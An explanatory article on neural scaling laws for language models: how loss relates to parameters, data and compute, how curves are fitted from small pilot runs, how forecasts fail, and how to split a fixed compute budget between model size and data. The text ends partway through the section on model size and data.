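# Scaling laws as forecasts of return on training compute, and how they guide spending

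## What a scaling law is and how to read its plot

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, that relates a machine-learning model's performance to the resources used to train it. For language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the formula usually relates prediction error to the size of the model, the amount of text it trained on, and the number of arithmetic operations the training took. Researchers found these formulas by measurement, and there is still no settled theory of why they hold. Because the results follow a regular pattern, a laboratory can train a set of small, cheap models, draw a curve through their results, and extend it to estimate how well a far more expensive model will perform. How much to trust that estimate depends a good deal on which plot it comes from, since two rather different plots are both called scaling laws.

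### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which a large model has many billions. During pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, an algorithm goes through a large amount of text and adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

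The usual measure of success is validation loss, the average error of next-token prediction on text that the developers held back from training. (Many papers call it test loss.) Chang, in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the formula, which for a text of T tokens is:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

The loss L is the average, over a text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that occurred. A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and e^(−L) is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens, so a loss of 2.3 corresponds to about 10 percent. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI study that made the subject famous, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same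 probability would have had a loss of about 10.8.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a run, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues estimated it with a rule of thumb that researchers still use:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations as that, which brings the total to about six per parameter per token. For Meta's Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates about 7.7 × 10²³ from the hours the chips ran, so the rule is accurate enough for a plot that spans many powers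 of ten.

### Why a power law looks like a straight line

Researchers plot each finished run as a point, with compute on the horizontal axis and validation loss on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal ratios. For example, the step from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP is as wide as the step from 10²³ to 10²⁴. On linear axes, one very large run would squeeze all the others against the left edge.

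In Kaplan and colleagues' compute plot, each training run traces a falling line because its loss drops as it uses more compute. For each compute budget, they took the lowest loss that a model of any size had reached within that budget, and fitted their law to the lower edge these points form.

A power law is a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. For loss and compute it has the form

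L = (C₀ / C)^α

where α is the exponent and C₀ a constant. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = α log C₀ − α log C, which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. The exponent is therefore the steepness of the line on the plot, and C₀ sets its height. The reverse inference, from a straight-looking line to a power law, is less safe. Over a short range other formulas look much the same. Chang's slides, for instance, describe the loss in Kaplan and colleagues' plot against model size as falling linearly with the logarithm of size, which is a different law and would give lower losses far beyond the data.

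For compute, Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. The next tenfold takes 11 percent off what is left, which brings the loss to 79 percent of where it began, and a third brings it to 71 percent. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, about a million. In their fit C₀ is 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), and the formula gives these values:

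| Compute (petaflop-days) | Loss (nats per token) | Drop from the row above | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | | 7% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 0.29 | 9% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 0.26 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 0.23 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 0.20 | 19% |

Only the first two rows fall within the range of the study's experiments. Its largest models had about 1.5 billion parameters, and training one with the study's standard settings took about 14 petaflop-days. The remaining rows are extrapolations, or predictions from the curve for runs larger than any used to fit it.

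The table shows why people can react to the same curve in opposite ways. The returns are predictable, because each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same proportion. They also diminish severely per unit of compute. Going from 1 to 10 petaflop-days takes 9 more petaflop-days and lowers the loss by 0.29. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 takes 9,000 more and lowers it by 0.20, which is about 1,400 times less per petaflop-day. Kaplan and colleagues say that a power law implies diminishing returns, though they stress the regularity more. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises the philosopher Toby Ord as arguing from such laws that progress will hit a wall fairly quickly unless something else sustains it. The arithmetic doesn't settle the matter, because the vertical axis shows loss, and a given cut in loss might be worth very little or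 a great deal. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss brings better results on the language tasks people care about.

The scatter of the points around the line matters too. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that random choices in training, such as the starting values of the parameters, change the final loss by roughly 0.02. That is less than a tenth of the drop in loss from a tenfold increase in compute in any row of the table, so this variation cannot hide the trend over a wide range of compute, but it can easily hide the difference between two runs of similar size.

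### The floor

No model can bring its loss on real text to zero, because text is not fully predictable. After the words "she went to the" there are many legitimate continuations, and even a perfect predictor would have to divide its probability among them. Some loss therefore remains however much anyone spends. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, built this into the formula by adding a constant:

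L = L∞ + (C₀ / C)^α

L∞ is the irreducible loss, or floor, and the second term is the reducible loss, which shrinks as resources increase. The plot looks nearly straight while the reducible loss is large compared with the floor, then flattens towards L∞ as the reducible loss shrinks.

The cleanest example from Henighan and colleagues is a set of models that predict the pixels of 8-by-8-pixel images. The fit has a floor of 3.13 nats per token and an exponent of 0.19, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about 35 percent of the reducible loss, a much higher rate than in language. But between 0.1 and 1 petaflop-day, the total loss in the formula falls only from 3.18 to 3.16, about half a percent, because the reducible part is already so small. They plotted the loss with the floor subtracted, which makes the curve a straight line again. A reader who overlooks the label on the vertical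 axis could think the loss has plenty of room to fall when it is already close to its floor.

However, a flattening loss curve is weaker evidence of exhausted returns than it looks. Henighan and colleagues trained image models of this kind further to classify photographs, and classification kept improving with model size along a power law, even at sizes where the pixel-prediction loss had nearly stopped falling. They concluded that much of the meaning in an image may lie in the last small part of the loss.

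The floor is also hard to locate because it is estimated from the fit and cannot be observed directly. Henighan and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of the data, its inherent unpredictability, which assumes that an infinitely large model of the same design could match the data exactly. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) uses the same split and identifies the floor with the Bayes error, the error of the best possible predictor. Henighan and colleagues reported that they could not yet estimate the entropy of natural language, even with data from the largest language models. They took their compute law for language from the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, and that law is a power law with exponent 0.048 and no floor. Kaplan and colleagues saw no levelling off either but said that it must eventually happen. Using a rough argument, they estimated that their formulas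 must fail at or before about 10,000 petaflop-days and a loss of about 1.7, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. The last row of the table is at that point. A formula without a floor will always forecast too low a loss if it is extended far enough.

### From data size to compute

Modern work on these curves began with the effect of training set size. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu studied how error falls as the training set grows in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They shuffled each training set and cut it into portions that roughly doubled in size, spanning a 100- to 1,000-fold range. For each portion they searched for the model size that fitted best, and they scored every model on the same held-back data. The work took roughly fifty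 years of processor time.

The points fell on power laws in all four fields, but the slopes surprised Hestness and colleagues. Earlier theory had often predicted exponents of 1/2 or 1, as Epoch AI's *Scaling Laws Literature Review* notes, and they mostly found values between 0.07 and 0.35. Error fell among the slowest for their word-level language models, with an exponent of 0.0656. With an exponent of 1/2, ten times the data would cut the error by about two thirds; at 0.0656 it cuts it by 14 percent. Two quite different network designs gave almost the same slope for language, and improvements in design lowered the line without making it steeper. Hestness and colleagues concluded from this that one can project the computation needed to reach a given accuracy before building the system. They also found that some large runs landed above the line, and that retuning the training settings usually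 closed much of the gap. A point above the line may therefore mean that the law is failing, or only that the model was trained badly.

Kaplan and colleagues extended the method to Transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and added model size and compute as axes. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and their datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and the compute law held across eight powers of ten. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Each exponent applies only while neither of the other resources limits performance. For example, a model trained on too little text stops improving however large it grows. They also advised how to divide a budget between model size and data, and researchers at DeepMind later revised that advice.

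These numbers describe particular experiments and are not universal constants. The height of the line changes with the choice of vocabulary. In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law studies, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn that the equation, training setup and optimisation method vary from paper to paper, and that each can change the fitted law.

### The other plot that goes by the name

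Everything so far concerns one family of models, trained by one developer with the same recipe on the same kind of text, with only the scale changing. Another kind of chart includes models from many companies and puts a benchmark score, the result on a fixed test of some skill, on the vertical axis. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, by Denain for Epoch AI, plots scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Above about 10²⁴ FLOP, accuracy rises by around 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the rise is around 17 points, with much more noise.

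The trend is real, but individual models can fall far from it. Epoch AI estimates that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and it scored 33 percent on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek-V2, released eleven months later with about a twentieth of that compute, scored 42 percent. GPT-4's horizontal position on the plot is also uncertain, because OpenAI has not published its training compute, and Epoch AI's 90 percent interval runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Scores rose with compute among Meta's Llama 3 models, which share a training recipe. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 30 percent, and the 70-billion version, with about eleven times the compute, scored 38 percent.

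Some charts plot scores against release date instead of compute. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Models without that training improved by 6 points a year. Scores on such a chart rise over time because of better data and new methods as well as more compute, so the slope doesn't measure the return on compute.

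Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, put the relation between the two kinds of plot into equations. Within a family, the logarithm of the error is roughly a straight line in the logarithm of compute, but each family's line has its own slope and height. They scored 77 models from 21 families on a common set of benchmarks and reduced the results to a single measure of general ability. Within each family whose compute they could establish, that measure rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). Families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into ability. Much of the scatter in a chart of unrelated models comes from such differences between recipes, so it gives little reason to doubt that one laboratory, holding its own recipe fixed,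 could forecast its next run. The forecast would cover only that recipe, and Ruan and colleagues point out that most families contain just three to five models, which is very few points for fitting a line.

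## Fitting the curve with small training runs and testing its forecasts

Studies follow much the same steps to get from small training runs to a forecast. Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) carried out every step in *Predict before you train*, including the expensive last one of training the large models to test the forecast. Their work is a good example, though it comes from particle physics.

### From pilot runs to a forecast

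Uslu and colleagues trained Transformers to classify jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. Each particle in a jet is a token, and the model assigns the whole jet to one of 210 classes. The loss works as it does for language, except that the right answer is a class instead of the next token.

The first step is to hold everything except scale constant. In one study, researchers kept a single network design, held the ratio of its width to its depth near 100 as it grew, and drew every example from one collection of about a billion jets. If the design or the data had changed along with the size, the curve would have mixed the effects of those changes with the effect of scale.

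Next they set ten compute budgets, the largest 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and trained models of different sizes at each, for a total of 136 combinations of budget and size. At a given budget, a larger model sees fewer examples. For each combination they tried different random seeds and learning rates (how far each training step moves the parameters). They kept only the run with the lowest loss, because a scaling law describes what a given amount of resources can achieve, and a badly trained run understates that.

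What happens to the surviving runs depends on the formula. A formula in compute alone needs only the best run at each budget, which is the lower edge that Kaplan and colleagues fitted. Uslu and colleagues wanted to vary size and data separately, so they kept all 136 points and fitted the form that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind made standard in 2022, in the study known as Chinchilla after the model it produced:

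L = A/N^α + B/D^β + L∞

The first term is the loss that comes from limited model size, the second is the loss that comes from limited data, and L∞ is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. A program searches for the values of A, α, B, β and L∞ that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. Uslu and colleagues compared logarithms of the losses, so that errors are measured as proportions of the loss, and gave large errors less weight than squaring would, so that one failed run cannot distort the whole curve. They also started the search from many places, because a single search can end at a mediocre fit. The fit gave a size exponent α of about 0.23 and a data exponent β of about 0.06.

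The pilot runs need to vary model size and training tokens independently. If every pilot model had received, say, 20 tokens per parameter, both terms of the formula would have shrunk together, and with similar exponents the fit could not have separated their contributions. It might still forecast well for a larger model at the same ratio, but it would be a poor guide to other ratios.

To forecast a planned model's loss, one puts its size and amount of training data into the fitted formula. The largest model of Uslu and colleagues had 397 million parameters and went through the billion jets about 2.8 times. For this model, the size term is about 0.02 and the data term is about 0.74, so the forecast loss is about 0.76.

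Pilot runs also use compute, and a thorough grid can need hundreds of them. To reduce this, Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning*, gave every pilot model a small initial share of compute, then repeatedly stopped the least promising models and divided more compute among the rest. Current loss alone is a poor basis for choosing which models to stop, because small models learn fast and then level off, so they added a statistical model that predicts where each learning curve is heading. They report using up to 98.7 percent less compute than training every model to the end. They also point out that a fitted law depends on the range of compute and the set of models used to fit it, and that very large models would give a different law from small ones.

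### What poor tuning does to the fit

The learning rate is one of a dozen or so settings, called hyperparameters, that a developer chooses before training. A poor choice leaves a model with a higher loss than its size and data allow, and its point on the plot doesn't reveal the problem. Random variation in this excess loss scatters the points and makes the fitted curve less certain. Excess loss that varies with model size is worse, because it changes the curve's slope while the fit can still look clean.

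Under the language-model law in the previous section, the loss is 2.66 at 1 petaflop-day and 2.11 at 100. Suppose the developers tune the smaller model badly, so that it finishes at 2.76. A straight line through the two points on the logarithmic plot is then too steep, and its forecast for an expensive model trained with 10,000 petaflop-days is too optimistic, with a loss of 1.62 where the true law gives 1.68.

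Small models do seem harder to tune. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) picked hyperparameters at random for models of many sizes and measured how often the loss came close to the best found at that size. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the random choices landed within 0.1 bits per character of the best, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. With four random tries, the chance that at least one lands that close is therefore about 28 percent for the small model and 73 percent for the larger one. A laboratory that spends the same tuning effort at every size will tend to leave its smallest models furthest above their true line, which is the tilt in the example. The margin of 0.1 bits per character is also generous. At about four characters to a token, it is nearly 0.3 nats per token, as much as the loss falls with ten times the compute in the previous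 section's table.

Lourie and colleagues then asked how much tuning it takes for a scaling law to appear. They fitted the formula to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million. With 4 hyperparameter configurations per model size, no law was visible, and with 16 the data were still too noisy to estimate it reliably. With 64 the law was clear but its forecasts were weak, and they became accurate only with 256. Researchers have disagreed about how to count parameters, but the choice mattered less than they had supposed, as all six methods the team tried gave a reasonable law. Gradually lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, a standard practice, cut the squared error of the forecast on the test model by 98 percent.

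Earlier surveys had concluded that scaling laws fitted to models under about 100 million parameters are unreliable. Lourie and colleagues respond by attributing this to inadequate tuning, and very small models need little enough compute to tune properly. If size and data grow together, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

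Developers can't try 256 configurations of a frontier model, so they have to choose its settings using small models. Carrying those settings over unchanged is risky, since in an ordinary setup the best learning rate shifts as a network gets wider. In 2022, Greg Yang and colleagues published a method called hyperparameter transfer, which rescales each layer's initial weights and learning rate according to the network's width, so that one training step changes the network's behaviour by a similar amount at any width. The best learning rate for a small model then stays close to the best for a large one. Alternatively, developers can fit separate scaling laws for the best settings themselves. Either approach helps the forecast, because developers can tune the pilot models well with fewer tries and train the large model about as well as the models used to fit the curve.

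Lourie and colleagues found that transfer gets easier with scale because large models are less sensitive to their settings. The exception in their experiments was an older Transformer design that normalises (rescales) the signals inside the network after each layer's main operation. Its sensitivity fell only slightly with size. A laboratory with an unusual architecture therefore has to check that tuning gets easier as the model grows before relying on transfer.

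### Forecasts checked against the large run

Studies usually report forecast errors as a percentage of the loss, and a small error in loss can correspond to a large error in compute. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, a 1 percent error in loss is equivalent to misjudging compute by about 22 percent, and a 5 percent error is equivalent to misjudging it by a factor of 2.7.

The most famous test is OpenAI's. Its technical report on GPT-4, in 2023, plotted final loss against compute for a series of smaller models, using the company's own code, which was not in the training data, as the test text. The curve fitted to the smaller models passed through the point for GPT-4. As Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, notes, those models had at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. On Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that puts the largest of them at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 24 petaflop-days.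 No other test described here extrapolates nearly so far. It is also a single run by a company that chose what to publish, and OpenAI disclosed neither the model's size nor its compute, so no outsider can redo the fit. (The same report forecast a coding score, which is a different problem from forecasting loss.)

Uslu and colleagues fitted their formula to the 136 data points from the pilot runs. They then tested its forecasts by training five larger models, the last with 113 times the compute of the largest pilot run.

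| Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Forecast loss | Measured loss | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

The forecasts were much more accurate than assuming no improvement beyond the pilot runs. By the fitted formula, the best loss achievable at the top pilot budget, with a single pass over the data, was about 0.84. Using that figure as the forecast for the largest model would have given an error of about 10 percent, while the law's error was 0.22 percent. But the five measured losses differ by only 0.028 from first to last, and the law's largest error, 0.005, is nearly a fifth of that. The test is therefore strong evidence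 that the law forecasts the level of the loss, but weaker evidence that it forecasts how much each further increase in size would lower it. The test also extended the law in an unplanned way. The pilot runs used each jet at most once, while the five large models went through the collection almost three times, and the formula counted each repeat as a new jet. The forecasts were still accurate, though the experiments do not separate the value of a repeated jet from that of a new one.

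Neither study compared formulas. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, did so for language models at Meta. Their complaint about the Chinchilla formula is that it simply adds a term for size and a term for data, which implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model is large or small. They measured how the loss changed across a large grid of runs and found that raising both together helps more than the separate effects would add up to. Their own formula puts one exponent, k, around the sum:

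L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + L∞

When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. They fitted this formula, the Chinchilla formula and a more elaborate one called Farseer to two grids of runs. The first was the existing 404-run grid for which Farseer was developed, and the second was their own 134-run grid, SK-Grid. They held back a few runs with larger models and more data than any in the fit, seven from the Farseer grid and three from SK-Grid. They also repeated the fits using only the edges of each grid that needed little compute, meaning small models trained on varying amounts of data and models of varying size trained on very little data. The table gives the average error on the held-back runs, as a percentage of the loss.

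| Formula | Farseer, full grid | Farseer, cheap edges | SK-Grid, full grid | SK-Grid, cheap edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2.46 | 9.82 | 5.17 | 14.63 |
| Farseer | 2.43 | 2.37 | 3.98 | 4.64 |
| Skaling | 2.31 | 1.51 | 0.70 | 1.15 |

Using the same conversion as before, the Chinchilla formula's 5.17 percent error on SK-Grid corresponds to misjudging compute by a factor of about 2.7, and its 14.63 percent error to a factor of about 15. The Skaling formula's 0.70 percent error corresponds to misjudging compute by about 15 percent. The Skaling formula's advantage is large on SK-Grid but close to nothing on the full Farseer grid, where repeated fits differ from each other by more than the formulas do. It also forecast the seven large Farseer runs better from the edges of the grid than from the full grid, which took ten times as much compute. This suggests that results based on three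 or seven runs can vary a good deal. Someone other than the formula's inventors should repeat the comparison.

The Chinchilla formula fitted both full grids closely, explaining over 99 percent of the variation in loss with an average error of about 0.8 percent, but its forecasts for the large SK-Grid runs were off by 5 percent. A close fit to the pilot runs is therefore weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate. Videau and colleagues found the largest errors where model size and data were most out of balance, such as a small model trained on a great deal of text. They also say that frontier laboratories forecast almost entirely with one-variable compute laws and keep tokens per parameter fixed. This avoids the most unbalanced runs, but it doesn't show whether the fixed ratio is a good one.

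The results favour the method on compute. All the SK-Grid runs used for fitting took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in total, roughly a third of what one of the held-back runs took, and the low-compute edges took about a fifteenth.

### Good fits that forecast badly

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) has a section on how tricky fitting is in practice. A small calculation shows the main difficulty. It compares the language-model law from the previous section, which has no floor, with a second law that has a floor of 1.0, adjusted so that both have the same loss and slope at 10 petaflop-days. In this example, the pilot runs cover 1 to 100 petaflop-days.

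| Compute (petaflop-days) | Loss, no floor | Loss, floor of 1.0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 2.12 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 1.75 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.33 | 1.51 | 0.17 |

Within the pilot range, the two laws differ by at most about 0.01, which is less than the random variation of about 0.02 between runs, so a handful of pilot runs is not enough to tell them apart. The gap grows to 0.08 at a hundred times the pilots' compute and to 0.17 at ten thousand times, the distance of the GPT-4 forecast. A forecast at that distance depends almost entirely on a floor that the pilot runs hardly constrain.

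Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem. They drew several independent samples of 128 runs at 4 to 34 million parameters and fitted a law to each. The laws agreed well near the data, but their estimates of the floor varied wildly, and far enough beyond the data, those estimates determined the forecasts. This affected their comparison of the older Transformer design with the current one, which normalises before each layer's main operation. When they let each design have its own floor, the older one appeared to overtake the current one at sizes beyond those they had tested. When they assumed a common floor, the current design stayed ahead. They trusted the comparison near the data, which favoured the current design, and advise against picking a winner from the extrapolated loss alone. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas reached a compatible result in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*.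 They estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws from 485 published models, and the forecasts were generally most accurate when they came from models close in size to the target.

The particle-physics fit has the same weakness. With the floor fixed at zero, the data exponent β is 0.059, and refits on subsets of the runs put it between 0.057 and 0.063. That narrow range depends on the assumed floor. Uslu and colleagues found that a floor anywhere from 0 to about 0.2 fits equally well, and that β can rise to about 0.09 if the floor isn't zero.

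Intervals can also be too narrow because of a mistake. The Chinchilla study trained over 400 language models and used three methods to find the best balance between model size and data, the third of which was fitting the formula above. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, recovered the data points from the study's published plots and refitted the formula. The original fit did not pass through the recovered points, and it disagreed with the study's first two methods. According to *Chinchilla Scaling*, the confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow, because intervals that tight would have needed more than 600,000 training runs and the study had fewer than 500. One of the Chinchilla researchers later explained that the fitting program had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. The average was so small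 that the search stopped before it reached the best fit. The refit agrees with the other two methods, so the error did not overturn the study's main advice. Still, for two years the published formula and intervals were the standard tool for this kind of forecast.

A fitting method can give biased answers even when the data are perfect. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, found this when they tested a common shortcut on synthetic data with no noise. The shortcut fits a parabola to the loss at each compute budget to find the best model size. In simulations on Open Athena's companion page, also titled *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, it recovered the exponents correctly but put the whole line at the wrong height whenever the size and data exponents differed. More pilot runs would not fix this kind of error, and a confidence interval computed from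 the scatter of the points would not reveal it.

A formula that fits the conditions that produced it may still be wrong for the planned run. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point out that researchers calibrated the standard laws on plentiful text that the model sees once, and argue that the Chinchilla formula has structural flaws when data are scarce. Outsiders often cannot check which conditions applied. Li and colleagues reviewed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that most left out details needed to reproduce the fit.

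### What a forecast interval should contain

Many of the intervals in this literature come from the Chinchilla study's procedure of refitting the formula on many random subsets, each holding 80 percent of the runs, and reporting the range that covers the middle 80 percent of the results. This range measures how much the fitted numbers depend on which pilot runs were included, but it understates that dependence because the subsets overlap heavily, which makes the refits more alike than fits to fresh sets of runs would be. For a simple average, refits on 80 percent subsets spread only half as widely as averages from fresh sets would.

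A more serious omission is that an interval for the curve doesn't include the ways a single run can differ from the curve. The large run has its own random seed, and Kaplan and colleagues' figure of 0.02 is a reasonable first guess at how much the seed alone can change its loss. The pilot points are also the best of several tries, while the large run is usually the only try, so on average its loss should be slightly higher than the curve predicts. Finally, a bug or an unsuitable learning rate can raise the loss a great deal, and nothing comparable can lower it, so the interval should extend further above the forecast than below it.

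The forecast interval should allow the floor and the exponents to vary together, since a high floor with a steep exponent can fit the pilot runs as well as a low floor with a shallow one. It should also account for the choice of formula, so if the Chinchilla and Skaling formulas fit the pilot runs about equally well but give different forecasts for the large run, the interval should cover both.

For a run of 10,000 petaflop-days, a hundred times the largest pilot, the forecasts from the two laws in the table are 1.68 and 1.75. Allowing 0.02 either way for random variation gives a range of 1.66 to 1.77. The largest pilot reached a loss of 2.11, so the planned run should lower the loss by between 0.34 and 0.45. That range is much wider than the subset method would give for either law alone, and it still assumes that nothing goes wrong in the large run and that the floor is no higher than 1.0.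 Every loss in the range is an improvement on the pilot, which may be enough to decide to go ahead. Choosing between two recipes whose forecasts differ by 0.05 would need far better evidence.

A laboratory can test a forecast interval before relying on it by holding back its largest pilot runs, forecasting their loss from the smaller ones, and counting how often the measured loss falls inside the interval. If this happens much less often than the stated percentage, the interval is too narrow. The interval for the real run should be widened even more, because that run usually lies further from the data than any held-back pilot.

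## Dividing a fixed compute budget between model size and data

A laboratory usually knows its compute budget before it designs a model, because the budget depends on how many chips it has and how long it can run them. It then has to choose between training a larger model on less text and training a smaller one on more. If it keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed from run to run, it can forecast its next run well even if that ratio wastes half its compute. Several laboratories chose such ratios between 2020 and 2022 because they followed a scaling law that recommended them.

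### The best split for a given budget

The Chinchilla formula from the previous section makes the choice a matter of calculation. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, paired it with the rule of thumb for cost:

L = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

C = 6 × N × D

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" takes the form of its loss formula from a standard breakdown of a model's error, and the formula assumes that the model sees each token only once. Theory for much simpler cases gives exponents of 1/2 for both model size and data, but the measured exponents were lower, at about 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data.

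Once C is fixed, N and D are no longer independent. The cost rule gives D = C/(6N), and putting that into the formula leaves N as the only unknown:

L = L∞ + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the size term shrinks and the data term grows. The loss is lowest where a small proportional increase in N lowers the first term by exactly as much as it raises the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives that condition:

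α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Solving it together with the cost rule gives the compute-optimal model, the one with the lowest loss for its budget:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are 1/2, so model size and data should each grow with the square root of compute. Substituting N and D back into the formula shows that the size term and the data term both fall in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), so the whole reducible loss does too. This exponent is smaller than either α or β, because each increase in compute has to pay for more parameters and more text at once.

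The constants below come from Epoch AI's refit, which corrected the error in the original fit: L∞ = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these constants, the reducible loss falls as compute grows, with an exponent of 0.178, so ten times the compute removes about a third of it.

| Compute (FLOP) | Best model size | Best amount of data | Tokens per parameter | Loss | Drop from the row above |
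|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²¹ | 7 billion | 144 billion | 21 | 2.17 | |
| 6 × 10²² | 23 billion | 441 billion | 19 | 2.05 | 0.12 |
| 6 × 10²³ | 74 billion | 1.36 trillion | 18 | 1.97 | 0.08 |
| 6 × 10²⁴ | 240 billion | 4.2 trillion | 17 | 1.92 | 0.05 |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 780 billion | 12.8 trillion | 16 | 1.89 | 0.03 |

Small changes in the exponents matter when extrapolating this far. Rounding them to 0.35 and 0.37 changes the third row to about 80 billion parameters, 1.25 trillion tokens and a loss of 1.96. Epoch AI found the same rounding problem in the original paper, where Hoffmann and colleagues printed a data exponent of 0.28 instead of 0.2849. That rounding alone inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical training set of 100 billion tokens.

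The gains in the last column look small. Going from 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP lowers the loss by 0.05, or less than 3 percent, and raises the typical probability of the correct token from 13.9 to 14.7 percent. The standard error on the floor alone is 0.03. The law of Kaplan and colleagues, which has no floor, predicts a drop of 0.19 for the same step, more than three times as much. The two studies used different text and vocabularies, so their losses are only roughly comparable, but most of the difference comes from the floor. The comparison of Gopher and Chinchilla below gives a reason to doubt that returns have almost run out, even though the total loss in the refitted formula suggests it.

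The formula also shows how much compute a wrong split wastes. At 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a model twice the best size, trained on half the text, ends with a loss only 0.005 higher. The best split would reach that loss with 16 percent less compute. A model four times the best size ends with a loss 0.02 higher, which is equivalent to wasting about half the budget. These percentages are the same at every budget, because both terms shrink with compute at the same rate. A developer therefore doesn't need to hit the optimum exactly, but a fourfold error in size wastes a lot of compute, and developers made roughly that error.

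### Larger models on the same amount of text

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27, where C is training compute. A developer with ten times the compute would therefore make the model more than five times larger and train it on less than twice as much text. They reasoned that larger models learn more from each token, so the best use of a budget is to train a very large model and stop well before its loss levels off.

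The models that followed fit that advice closely. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and also trained on 300 billion tokens, and MT-NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion. The largest models had tripled in size in two years without training on more text, and MT-NLG had about half a token per parameter.

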